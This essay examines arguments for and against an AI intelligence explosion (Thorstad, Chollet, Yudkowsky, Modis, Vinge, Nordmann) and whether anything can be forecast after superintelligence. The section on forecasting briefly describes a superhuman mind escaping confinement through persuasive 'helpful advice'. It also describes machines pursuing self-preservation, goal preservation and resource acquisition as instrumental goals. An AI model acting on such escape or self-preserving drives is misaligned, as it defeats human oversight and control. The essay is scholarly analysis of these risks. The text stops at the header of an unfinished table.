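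A stronger reply is that past research slowed when humans were doing it. Each new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning and cannot be copied, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy software. Thorstad accepts that machines would handle large stocks of knowledge better than people do. However, he insists that good ideas become scarcer because of the problem itself, so machines would face the same partly depleted supply.

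Discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, but more researchers can still make more of them. If the number of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, progress speeds up even though each researcher achieves less. More researchers may not be enough, however. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), some sceptics think that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power, because they eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments.

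### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence would grow as fast as computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew at most linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad reasonably asks anyone who believes this to explain what "intelligent" means.

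He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This follows if intelligence depends on the logarithm of computing power, as the survey suggests, but not if intelligence merely grows more slowly than computing power. For example, if intelligence were the square root of computing power, doubling computing power every year would double intelligence every two years, which is slower but still exponential.

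The choice of scale also matters. Chess and Go ratings are roughly logarithmic. In the standard chess system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Walsh himself noted that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. This weakens the evidence from games, but not the evidence from protein folding or weather, where such ratings don't apply.

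### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, objected to the idea that a mind can improve on its own. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, drew a long answer from Yudkowsky in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.)

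As Yudkowsky quotes him, Chollet held that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, tools, other people and culture. He argued that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over their circumstances. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the other machines, which doesn't raise output. He also argued that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, so one AI couldn't build a better one alone, just as one person couldn't.

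Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that most of those problems belong to worlds without patterns. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. For example, one rule gives a coin's next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two in three. The rule is useless for a fair coin, but it learns any bias from experience, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent.

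He replied to the point about exceptional people that human brains differ very little from one another. The limits of the cleverest person don't show what a much better mind could do, just as the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show what people can do. As for culture, people built up their knowledge of Go over generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself.

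AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can surpass what a civilisation has learned. But the rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the program an easy and reliable test of every change, and AI research lacks such a test. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system's search for changes becomes self-improvement only when some criterion tracks genuine capability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, includes among the sceptics' results the finding that training a system on its own output, without any outside signal, makes it worse. This seems the best current version of Chollet's argument, because a machine that needs outside tests can improve only as fast as those tests allow.

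Yudkowsky would answer that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. He guessed that AI researchers who ran 1,000 times faster, with no new physics or biology experiments, might speed up progress by a factor of only 50. Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design would make the factor close to 1, which is much harder to believe.

Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how self-improving systems have progressed in the past. Chollet said that such systems, including science, make linear or S-shaped progress. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, which refutes the claim that no such system can grow exponentially. But he broadly agreed that science had recently advanced roughly linearly, and he blamed bureaucracy without showing that it was the cause.

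Walsh similarly distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without becoming any better at improving deep learning. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior in AI research, though he still called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six.

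Walsh's example is now out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that leading laboratories arguably already practise limited self-improvement under human direction, and notes that none of the sceptics' results puts a bound on its effects. It also reports that current systems lack research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. Sceptics can therefore still argue that self-improvement involves people, but they can no longer argue that it isn't happening.

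### Limits on speed and height

Physical laws will limit any thinking machine. Walsh added that intelligence may have limits of its own, just as brain size seems to limit people to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is either close to such a limit or far below it. Yampolskiy answered that the limits may be so distant that growth in intelligence would look like an explosion long before reaching them.

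Some individual skills do have a ceiling within reach. In 2007 researchers solved checkers, so no amount of extra intelligence can produce better play. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for scientific research. Arguing that one must exist doesn't help anyone determine whether it is at twice the human level or a million times that level.

Computational complexity also limits every machine. Some problems are undecidable, which means no procedure can solve every case, and others are solvable but quickly take too long as they grow. If the computing time doubles with each item added to a problem, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. People can't solve undecidable problems either, so these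 limits give no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level. His suggestion that quantum computers might escape these limits is weaker, since undecidable problems are undecidable for them too.

Thorstad points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He writes in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example shows only that a bottleneck would limit the speedup. A process ten times faster would still fit a decade of research into a year. Building factories, mining materials and generating electricity might well be such bottlenecks, and so might the size of transistors, which are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Each could slow the growth of intelligence for years without determining how far it eventually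 goes.

### S-shaped growth

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis tried to calculate how much growth remains. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The growth rate is proportional both to X and to the room left below the ceiling. At first there is plenty of room, so the curve looks exponential. When X reaches 13 per cent of M, the matching exponential is 15 per cent higher than X, and few people would confuse the two curves.

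Modis took this as the latest possible point for Kurzweil's "knee", if the knee is when growth that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. From that point, growth would reach a ceiling of about 7 times the level at the knee. In his examples of US oil production, Moore's law and world population, the ceiling was at most 14 times that level, which is too little for anything like a singularity.

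The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. Data that fit an exponential will fit a logistic about equally well whether its ceiling is ten or ten thousand times higher. Modis got his figure by assuming that a process can't have serious effects before it has reached about a tenth of its final size, but a process with a very high ceiling might have them much earlier.

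Modis's forecasts illustrate this. He allowed for at most an eightfold further rise in transistors per microprocessor. The most recent chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors. Thorstad gives a figure of 114 billion for 2022, about 37 times as many, though for a different kind of chip. Modis also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 to 33 per cent of people in ten years and then pause for about a decade, but well over half of people there are now online.

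Modis had a stronger argument against Kurzweil's kind of extrapolation. When he fitted an exponential to 28 milestones in the history of the universe, it implied infinite change by about 2022, which did not happen. His S-curve put the next milestone in 2033.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but holds that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. Modis replied that the successive curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Growth presumably must level off at some point, but that doesn't show it will do so before machines far surpass people.

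### The defences by Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad argues that his reasons put the burden of proof on those who defend the idea of an explosion, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it. He doesn't claim that these reasons make an explosion impossible.

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. One early case is weak evidence for the thesis, even if the thesis has to hold for only a few dozen generations.

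Bostrom offered five reasons to expect recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, to stay low. Thorstad finds three plausible: people could refine an emulated brain, train a system on more text, such as the Library of Congress, or add hardware. He sees no reason why superintelligence should follow, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. But no single person has read it all, so a machine that had might still be something new. The other two reasons are a single clever insight in software and a threshold of general reasoning beyond which a system rapidly improves itself. Thorstad says, fairly, that without evidence these only restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

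The most technical dispute is about Bostrom's hyperbolic model, in which capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Equal effort would then produce ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance would fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant, since the research needed for each doubling of hardware capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that hardware capacity isn't intelligence, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

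Whether it has depends on the scale. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of gain, while the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about three-million-fold over that period, with these results:

| If intelligence is measured by | Gain per year, 1971–2014 | Effort per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | Rises about 3,000,000-fold | Falls about 165,000-fold |
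| Logarithm of transistor count | Stays the same | Rises 18-fold |

On the first scale, recalcitrance falls almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. If machines supplied effort in proportion to their intelligence, growth would still be hyperbolic, with dI/dt roughly proportional to I^1.8. The rise in research effort therefore doesn't refute the model by itself. Thorstad's case depends on his other point, that a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as intelligent, which is well supported.

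### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is implausible before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Under that definition, probability theory implies that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 2 per cent, but a prior of 1 in 10 to about 69 per cent. The result depends heavily on the prior, for which Thorstad doesn't give a figure.

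One reason to give the singularity hypothesis a low prior is that most things that grow quickly soon level off. They do so largely because of depletion, bottlenecks and physical limits, which Thorstad lists as separate reasons for doubt. If the low prior already reflects those obstacles, treating them as further evidence against the hypothesis counts them twice.

The prior probability of a slowdown also depends on which past cases one compares with. Few things that grow keep growing through many orders of magnitude, but computer hardware has done so for fifty years. In Hanson's reconstruction, world output accelerated sharply only twice in two million years, which makes such a change very unlikely in any given century but not unprecedented. I.J. Good's machine, which would do its own research, would differ from all of these cases, and it isn't obvious which it would resemble most.

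The evidence needed also depends on which version of the hypothesis is being assessed. Intelligence that doubled every two years for twenty years would grow about as fast as transistor counts have. A thousandfold rise within 18 months has no precedent in hardware or in economic output, and Thorstad's demand for very strong evidence seems right in that case. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, similarly separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

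Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, but in the abstract of the published article, which has the same title, he calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, though he also makes the much stronger claim in the article that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. Showing that the arguments for a hypothesis are weak gives a reader no reason to raise their prior probability, but lowering it requires evidence against the hypothesis. Someone who began at 5 per cent and found both sides' arguments inconclusive would still be at 5 per cent, five times the probability that Chalmers thought sufficient to justify serious work on the subject.

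## Whether anything can be forecast beyond superintelligence

Thorstad and his opponents disagree about whether machines will ever far surpass people, but they all assume that we can reason about what would follow if they did. Vinge doubted this because he thought human models of the world would fail once greater-than-human intelligence existed, so even someone who correctly predicted its arrival could say little about what came next.

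### Vinge's claim in its strongest form

Vinge relied mainly on an analogy with evolution. He wrote that animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people much as people differ from the lower animals.

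Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster. He doubted that speed alone would produce a new level of insight, just as he doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. "Strong superhumanity" would be better in kind. Such minds might exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and change size to suit a problem.

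An analogy is weak evidence by itself, but these points support a better argument:

1. Any long-range forecast of human affairs relies on a model, often an unstated one, of the people whose decisions will shape them.
2. These models work tolerably well because forecasters are people too and can use their own minds as a guide.
3. Once superhuman minds exist, they will make the decisions that matter most.
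4. Nobody has a tested model of such minds.
5. So forecasts that depend on their decisions have no sound basis.

According to Vinge, science-fiction writers felt this difficulty first. They had once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

The conclusion covers only forecasts that depend on superhuman decisions. To show that nothing is predictable, one would also have to show that every interesting forecast depends on the details of those decisions, and that nothing we know about decision-makers in general applies to superhuman ones.

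### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that history is unpredictable, for reasons that don't involve machines. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the view that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
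2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we can't predict the future course of history.

As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper had developed his main arguments against historicism by 1935, but thought they showed only that it was a poor method. He later believed that he had refuted it for "strictly logical reasons". The logic is in the second step of his refutation. If we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already know it today. For example, anyone who had predicted the wheel in enough detail would thereby have invented it. Popper thought that calculating machines couldn't predict their own future results either.

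The logic holds for the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that they will learn something before they know what it is. In 1990 biologists planned to read the human genome in about fifteen years. They finished early, and they didn't need to know the sequence to make the forecast. Step 3 also goes further than the premises allow, because knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it. Popper accepted that his argument applies only as far as new knowledge affects events, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire mentions a related objection, that Marx, one of Popper's targets, described tendencies rather than making unconditional predictions.

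Popper's argument gives Vinge's only indirect support. It applied in the Stone Age as much as it does now, so it can't explain why foresight should fail at one particular event. But if machines made discoveries much faster than people do, more of what happened in the next ten years would depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, and Popper's limit would affect shorter forecasts than it does today. This would happen gradually as research sped up, whether or not any machine was more intelligent than a person.

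### The 1998 discussion

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians mailing list. This group most often disputed Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas Vinge noted that people usually objected that machines could never match the human mind.

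Vinge compared our chances of understanding superhuman minds to a goldfish's chances of understanding us. Hanson replied that this assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand those well above it. Goldfish fail because they seem unable to think abstractly. People can think abstractly and have general theories of language, logic and computation, so they may be able to grasp the nature of minds much more capable than their own. Individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no single member understands.

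Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He had also come to find a picture like Hanson's more plausible. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of all the processing beneath it.

Hanson's reply shows that superhuman minds might be comprehensible, but not that they would be predictable. Someone who can follow an explanation of a new kind of mind, once it has been given, wouldn't necessarily have been able to forecast what that mind would do. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations of the atmosphere but still can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month.

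Conversely, one can sometimes predict what one doesn't understand. Hal Finney argued in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that even insects do this. A butterfly has no idea what people are, but it avoids large animals, which often saves it from people who want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches live off us successfully. Finney concluded that we might predict posthumans in the simple respects that our models cover.

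Finney's butterfly example refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The butterfly's rule works against a child with a net but not against a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, because an insect's instincts cover only human behaviour that resembles dangers its ancestors survived. The behaviour that matters most to it may not resemble those dangers.

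Vinge eventually defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in this. He later complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge wouldn't defend his views on how soon or how fast. The complaint is fair, because a forecaster can't tell from "less understandable" which forecasts would still work.

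### Predicting the winner without the moves

In Yudkowsky's chess example, a beginner playing a grandmaster can predict with great confidence that the grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play equally well.

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict the winner much more reliably than the moves. Suppose the beginner can always narrow the grandmaster's next move down to three equally likely options. Over 40 moves, the chance of guessing the whole sequence is 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 12 billion billion. But if the grandmaster's rating is 800 points higher, the odds are about 100 to 1 in the grandmaster's favor.

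However, this forecast relies on knowing what the grandmaster wants. If the grandmaster had secretly decided to lose, the same skill would make a loss almost certain. It also relies on knowing the rules and on the large difference in strength. A beginner watching two grandmasters of unknown rating would have no basis for picking a winner. To apply Yudkowsky's reasoning to a superintelligence, we need some idea of its goals and of the rules it can't break.

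The laws of physics are the best candidates for such rules. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the 1998 commentators, wrote that almost certainly no machine could send signals faster than light, copy an unknown quantum state, or efficiently solve certain computing problems that are provably hard even for quantum computers. Vinge warned that some limits we consider fixed may turn out to be misconceptions. Still, believers in superintelligence generally accept that limits exist. Bostrom never claimed that intelligence could be infinite or bring omnipotence, as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out in reply to a critic who thought he had.

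These limits are reliable but usually too loose to be useful. If a superintelligence appeared on Earth, it couldn't affect anything more than 100 light years away within a century. This rules out effects on nearly all of the galaxy, but it doesn't rule out anything that a government or company would plan for.

A machine's goals are harder to predict, because it might have almost any. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that we can still predict some intermediate goals, because they help with almost any final one. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips both have reasons to keep existing, keep their goals unchanged, reason better, improve their technology and acquire resources. He had made a forecast of this kind in 1998, that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted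 Vinge's suggestion that advanced civilisations elsewhere might be too strange for us to interact with.

Nielsen was less sure that intelligence leads to expansion. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria don't compete for most of what they need. A superintelligence might likewise want something that we don't. Vinge agreed that it might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. Bostrom's argument works best for a machine with an open-ended goal, which more resources would always help it pursue. A machine whose goal is easy to satisfy completely might stop expanding once it had done so.

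Forecasters can predict a result without identifying the route to it. Muehlhauser and Salamon use the term "convergent outcomes" for results that can come about in several ways, such as the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, and note that people tend to underestimate how likely these are. With five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. If all five depend on the same scarce resource, they aren't independent, and the chance could be close to 20 per cent.

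### What intelligence, speed and unfamiliar goals rule out

Vinge's claim combines three reasons why the future might be hard to predict. The new minds would be more intelligent than we are, they would act faster, and they might want things that we don't. Each of these affects different forecasts, which fall into four kinds:

- **Paths:** the sequence of inventions, decisions and events.
- **Dates:** when something will happen.
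- **End states:** the condition in which the world eventually settles.
- **Bounds:** what can't happen, or can't exceed some limit.

Greater intelligence mainly prevents us from forecasting the path to an outcome, as in chess, where a weaker player can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. It also undermines limits inferred from what people have managed so far. Vinge, for example, thought that nobody could safely confine a superhuman mind, because it would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. A forecast that nobody will find a way to do something may therefore fail, unless the thing is physically impossible.

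Greater speed mainly prevents forecasts of dates. Simulated human researchers who think 1,000 times faster than we do would be no more intelligent than today's scientists, so someone who understood the field might correctly guess the order of their discoveries. But work that used to take 50 years could take anywhere from about 18 days to decades, depending on how much of it consisted of experiments that run at ordinary speed. The philosopher Max More argued in 1998 that superfast minds would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and institutions, so he expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity.

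A superintelligence's unfamiliar goals would mainly prevent us from forecasting end states. It might be able to turn the Earth into a garden or a computer, and we can't infer from its capabilities which it would choose. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. If so, we could list the values that influential people are likely to hold and forecast one outcome for each. He later took the chance of such a mistake much more seriously, which makes the list of possible outcomes far longer. He added that even if we knew the goal, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would best achieve it.

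| Forecast | Effect of greater intelligence | Effect of greater speed | Effect of unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Fails in detail | The order may survive | Only widely useful steps survive |
| Date | "Not before" dates become unreliable | Fails unless we know the speed-up | Fails for anything the machines might not want |
| End state | Survives if we know the goals | Survives | Fails |
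| Bound | Physical limits survive, limits of skill don't | Physical limits survive | Physical limits survive |

Vinge's conclusion follows for the first three kinds of forecast only if all three sources of unpredictability occur together, which isn't inevitable. Very fast simulations of human brains would be unpredictable mainly because of their speed, and a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted would have familiar goals. In each case, a different set of forecasts would still be possible.

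### Whether unpredictability is itself a prediction

"Nothing can be predicted after the singularity" looks like a prediction about what happens after the singularity. Let U be the claim that nobody can justify any belief about the world after the singularity. Suppose U is itself a belief about that world. Then if anyone could justify U, U would be false. U might still be true, but no argument could establish it.

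People usually resolve the contradiction by reading U as a claim about our own ignorance. Someone who says "I can't predict the lottery numbers", for example, hasn't predicted any numbers. But a good reason for believing U would still include beliefs about the later world. We know that we can't predict the lottery because we know how the machine mixes the balls. Vinge similarly based his argument that foresight would fail on forecasts that superhuman minds would exist, drive progress and think very differently from us. He also forecast that the post-singularity world would involve extremely high-bandwidth networking.

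The absolute claim also fails when it is put in terms of probability. Nielsen proposed that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have reason to give the possibilities unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. By this standard, complete unpredictability would mean giving every possible future the same probability. Those probabilities would depend on how someone listed the futures, so no set of them represents complete ignorance. Survival gets 50 per cent if the list is "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", but 25 per cent if the list divides extinction into three causes.

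The more limited claim that we can't predict the detailed path of events after superhuman intelligence arrives has none of these problems. It doesn't forecast a path, and it can rest on differences in capability and speed, just as a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves because the grandmaster plays much better. One could add that we can't predict dates without knowing how much faster research has become, or end states without knowing the machines' goals. This claim is coherent and probably true, and it keeps most of what Vinge wanted without giving anyone a reason to stop trying to forecast. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" was a mental block for many people who might otherwise have thought seriously about what comes after.

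The difference between the absolute claim and the limited one matters in practice. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who fully believed the world after the singularity was unknowable would have no reason to try to make it go well, because no action now would have foreseeable effects. Vinge didn't act as if he believed this. He urged people to set better initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify. In 1998 he said that thinking about what superhumans might be like could be "a matter of life and death" if change came slowly enough.

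### A fixed wall or a moving horizon

Vinge tied his limit on forecasting to an event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, rather than to a fixed date. If the event came thirty years later than he expected, the limit would move by thirty years too. Some participants in the 1998 debate thought the limit moved in another sense. Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is a horizon that depends on the observer. People see further as they become more capable, so they never reach it. He suggested that an internet civilisation was already incomprehensible to some people alive at the time.

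In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still preferred his own word, because "horizon" implies that the person travelling towards it stays the same throughout. He wrote that a child could be called an enhanced four-cell embryo, but that the change is so large that the description seems wrong. Lorrey's argument gives no reason to expect the horizon to recede for people who stay unenhanced.

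Whether it recedes for ordinary forecasters depends on how quickly they learn compared with how quickly the world changes. Suppose that errors in a forecast double at regular intervals, as they do in chaotic systems, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100 per cent. Then

horizon = doubling time of the error × log₂(100% / present error)

| Doubling time of the error | Present error | Horizon |
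|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 0.1 years | 1% | 8 months |
| 0.1 years | 0.1% | 1 year |

In the slower world, making information ten times more accurate extends the horizon by only 3.3 years, whereas speeding up events tenfold shortens it by nine-tenths. To see 6.6 years ahead in the faster world, a forecaster would need to know present conditions to within about one part in 10²⁰. For forecasts whose errors grow this way, Vinge was right to worry that faster change would overwhelm any improvement in method. But the horizon shortens steadily as change speeds up, which fits Hanson's description of a view that fades into fog better than Vinge's "opaque wall".

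Many errors don't grow this way. A small mistake about where a ball starts rolling in a bowl soon stops mattering, because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. If Bostrom is right that the first superintelligence would steer the world towards a particular outcome determined by its goals, and we knew those goals, that outcome might be easier to forecast than the events of the following month.

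Bounds also remain valid over time, and forecasters can discover new ones without waiting for new technology. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. As Nielsen observed, they learned something about every future machine, including any that a superintelligence might build, without knowing how any of them would work.

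## Whether ethics should reason about technologies that do not exist

Even if we can forecast some things about a world with superintelligence, that doesn't mean anyone should work on its ethics now. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that ethicists who debate such remote technologies usually treat a possibility as a fact and neglect the technologies people already have. He was writing about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and the hopes that it would let people live forever or read each other's minds. But he meant his criticism to apply to any ethical debate that first makes an incredible future look certain and then praises or condemns it.

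### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann describes a kind of sentence that begins with a technology that might exist and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, so that by the end the possibility is treated as inevitable. For example, if machines act more and more independently, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. If molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, we need to reorganise the economy for an age of abundance.

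Nordmann's most extreme example is about ageing. If we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. The faulty inference concludes from this that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. But de Grey is comparing the value of the two achievements and doesn't say how likely either is, so the example shows how bad the inference can get but not that he made it.

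The inference has four steps:

1. If technology T arrives, problem P will follow.
2. Nothing rules T out.
3. So P is coming.
4. So we must deal with P now.

The argument goes wrong at step 3, because the first two steps show only that P might come. If T has a 5 per cent chance of arriving and would cause P 60 per cent of the time, the chance of P by this route is 3 per cent. Step 4 doesn't follow either, because even if a problem is certain to come, it may be better to deal with it later, when people know more about it. Step 2 is also weaker than it sounds. Nordmann distinguishes what is physically possible (no law of nature forbids it) from what is technically possible (people can build it).

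People often drop the "if" from a claim about a future technology by extending a trend. Nordmann's example is a device that lets paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress the devices might match natural speech by 2020. At eight bits per letter, speech at 150 words a minute is about 6,000 bits. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have reached about four words a minute in 2020. If it had kept multiplying by the same factor, they would have overtaken speech by 2013. Two measurements aren't enough to show which to expect, and neither method gives 2020.

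Nordmann instead objected that faster spelling doesn't lead to reading thoughts, because nobody knows how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. By 2023 experimental implants could decode attempted speech at more than 60 words a minute, so the extrapolation was less foolish than he believed. But those implants pick up signals for moving the mouth and tongue, so they don't read thoughts in his sense.

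People can also forget that a technology is hypothetical when it is presented as a continuation of older ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature, which makes radical enhancement seem like the next step. Nordmann answered that these inventions make the world easier to live in for people with limited bodies and minds, without removing those limits. Even if Caplan's comparison shows that enhancement is nothing to be ashamed of, it can't show that anyone is about to achieve it.

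Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false", so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we can't be sure" to "both outcomes are equally likely". That seems unfair, since one can consider a possibility without giving it even odds. But Bostrom does need evidence for "could well", because if ignorance were enough, he could say the same about almost any invention.

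Nordmann's last criticism is that talk of enhanced human beings is unintelligible. He argued that we can't step outside ourselves to judge whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi, so we treat a person as a set of functions and ask whether each could be faster or stronger. This is a reasonable worry about plans to improve people, but it has little bearing on self-improving machines, because we can ask whether a machine would harm us without imagining what it is like to be one.

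### The singularity as a simple story

A year later, Nordmann applied the criticism to the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), where he argued that technology hadn't even been accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which he didn't equate with technological progress.

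This counts against Kurzweil's argument from accelerating change, though one family's experience is a rough measure. Good's argument is unaffected because it doesn't rely on a trend.

Nordmann also suggests why the idea survives criticism. Experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own subject, he wrote, but a large project may combine engineers, physiologists and economists, who have to trust each other's statements. They also want to believe that their contributions will add up to something wonderful, and "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". He offers no study to support this, but it is still a good reason to ask which specialist has checked each step of a forecast that draws on several fields.

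### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Nordmann's practical argument is that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to implausible futures have less for the present. In 2003 a group in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later, Nordmann and Rip (2009) wrote in *Mind the gap revisited* that the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but that most of the work was too futuristic. Ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts, though no device could read them. They mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also change their moods and even personalities.

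Nordmann and Rip argued that a common defence of speculative ethics, that raising an irrelevant concern is better than being unprepared, ignores what else the same people could have done. They also warned that fear of the most futuristic visions might cast a shadow over ordinary research. They wanted ethicists to check the quality of promises, since scientists, journalists and policymakers have little incentive to hold anyone to account for them.

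*Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, notes that when bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, bioethicists had something to study, because medicine was ancient and modern biotechnology had been advancing for decades. The 1975 Asilomar conference supports early ethics for a new technology more than ethics for one that doesn't exist. Biologists there agreed on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, a method of combining genes from different organisms, before it had caused any disaster. But the method already worked, and a later comparison with AI found that the risks discussed at the conference were overwhelmingly immediate.

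The scarcity of people's time is a good reason to compare ways of using it, but it doesn't show that speculative problems are always a worse use. Defenders of speculation reply that ignoring an unlikely but grave outcome is also a choice of values, because it gives weight to a harm's probability but not its severity. The invented figures below show what the comparison requires.

| | Present problem | Speculative problem |
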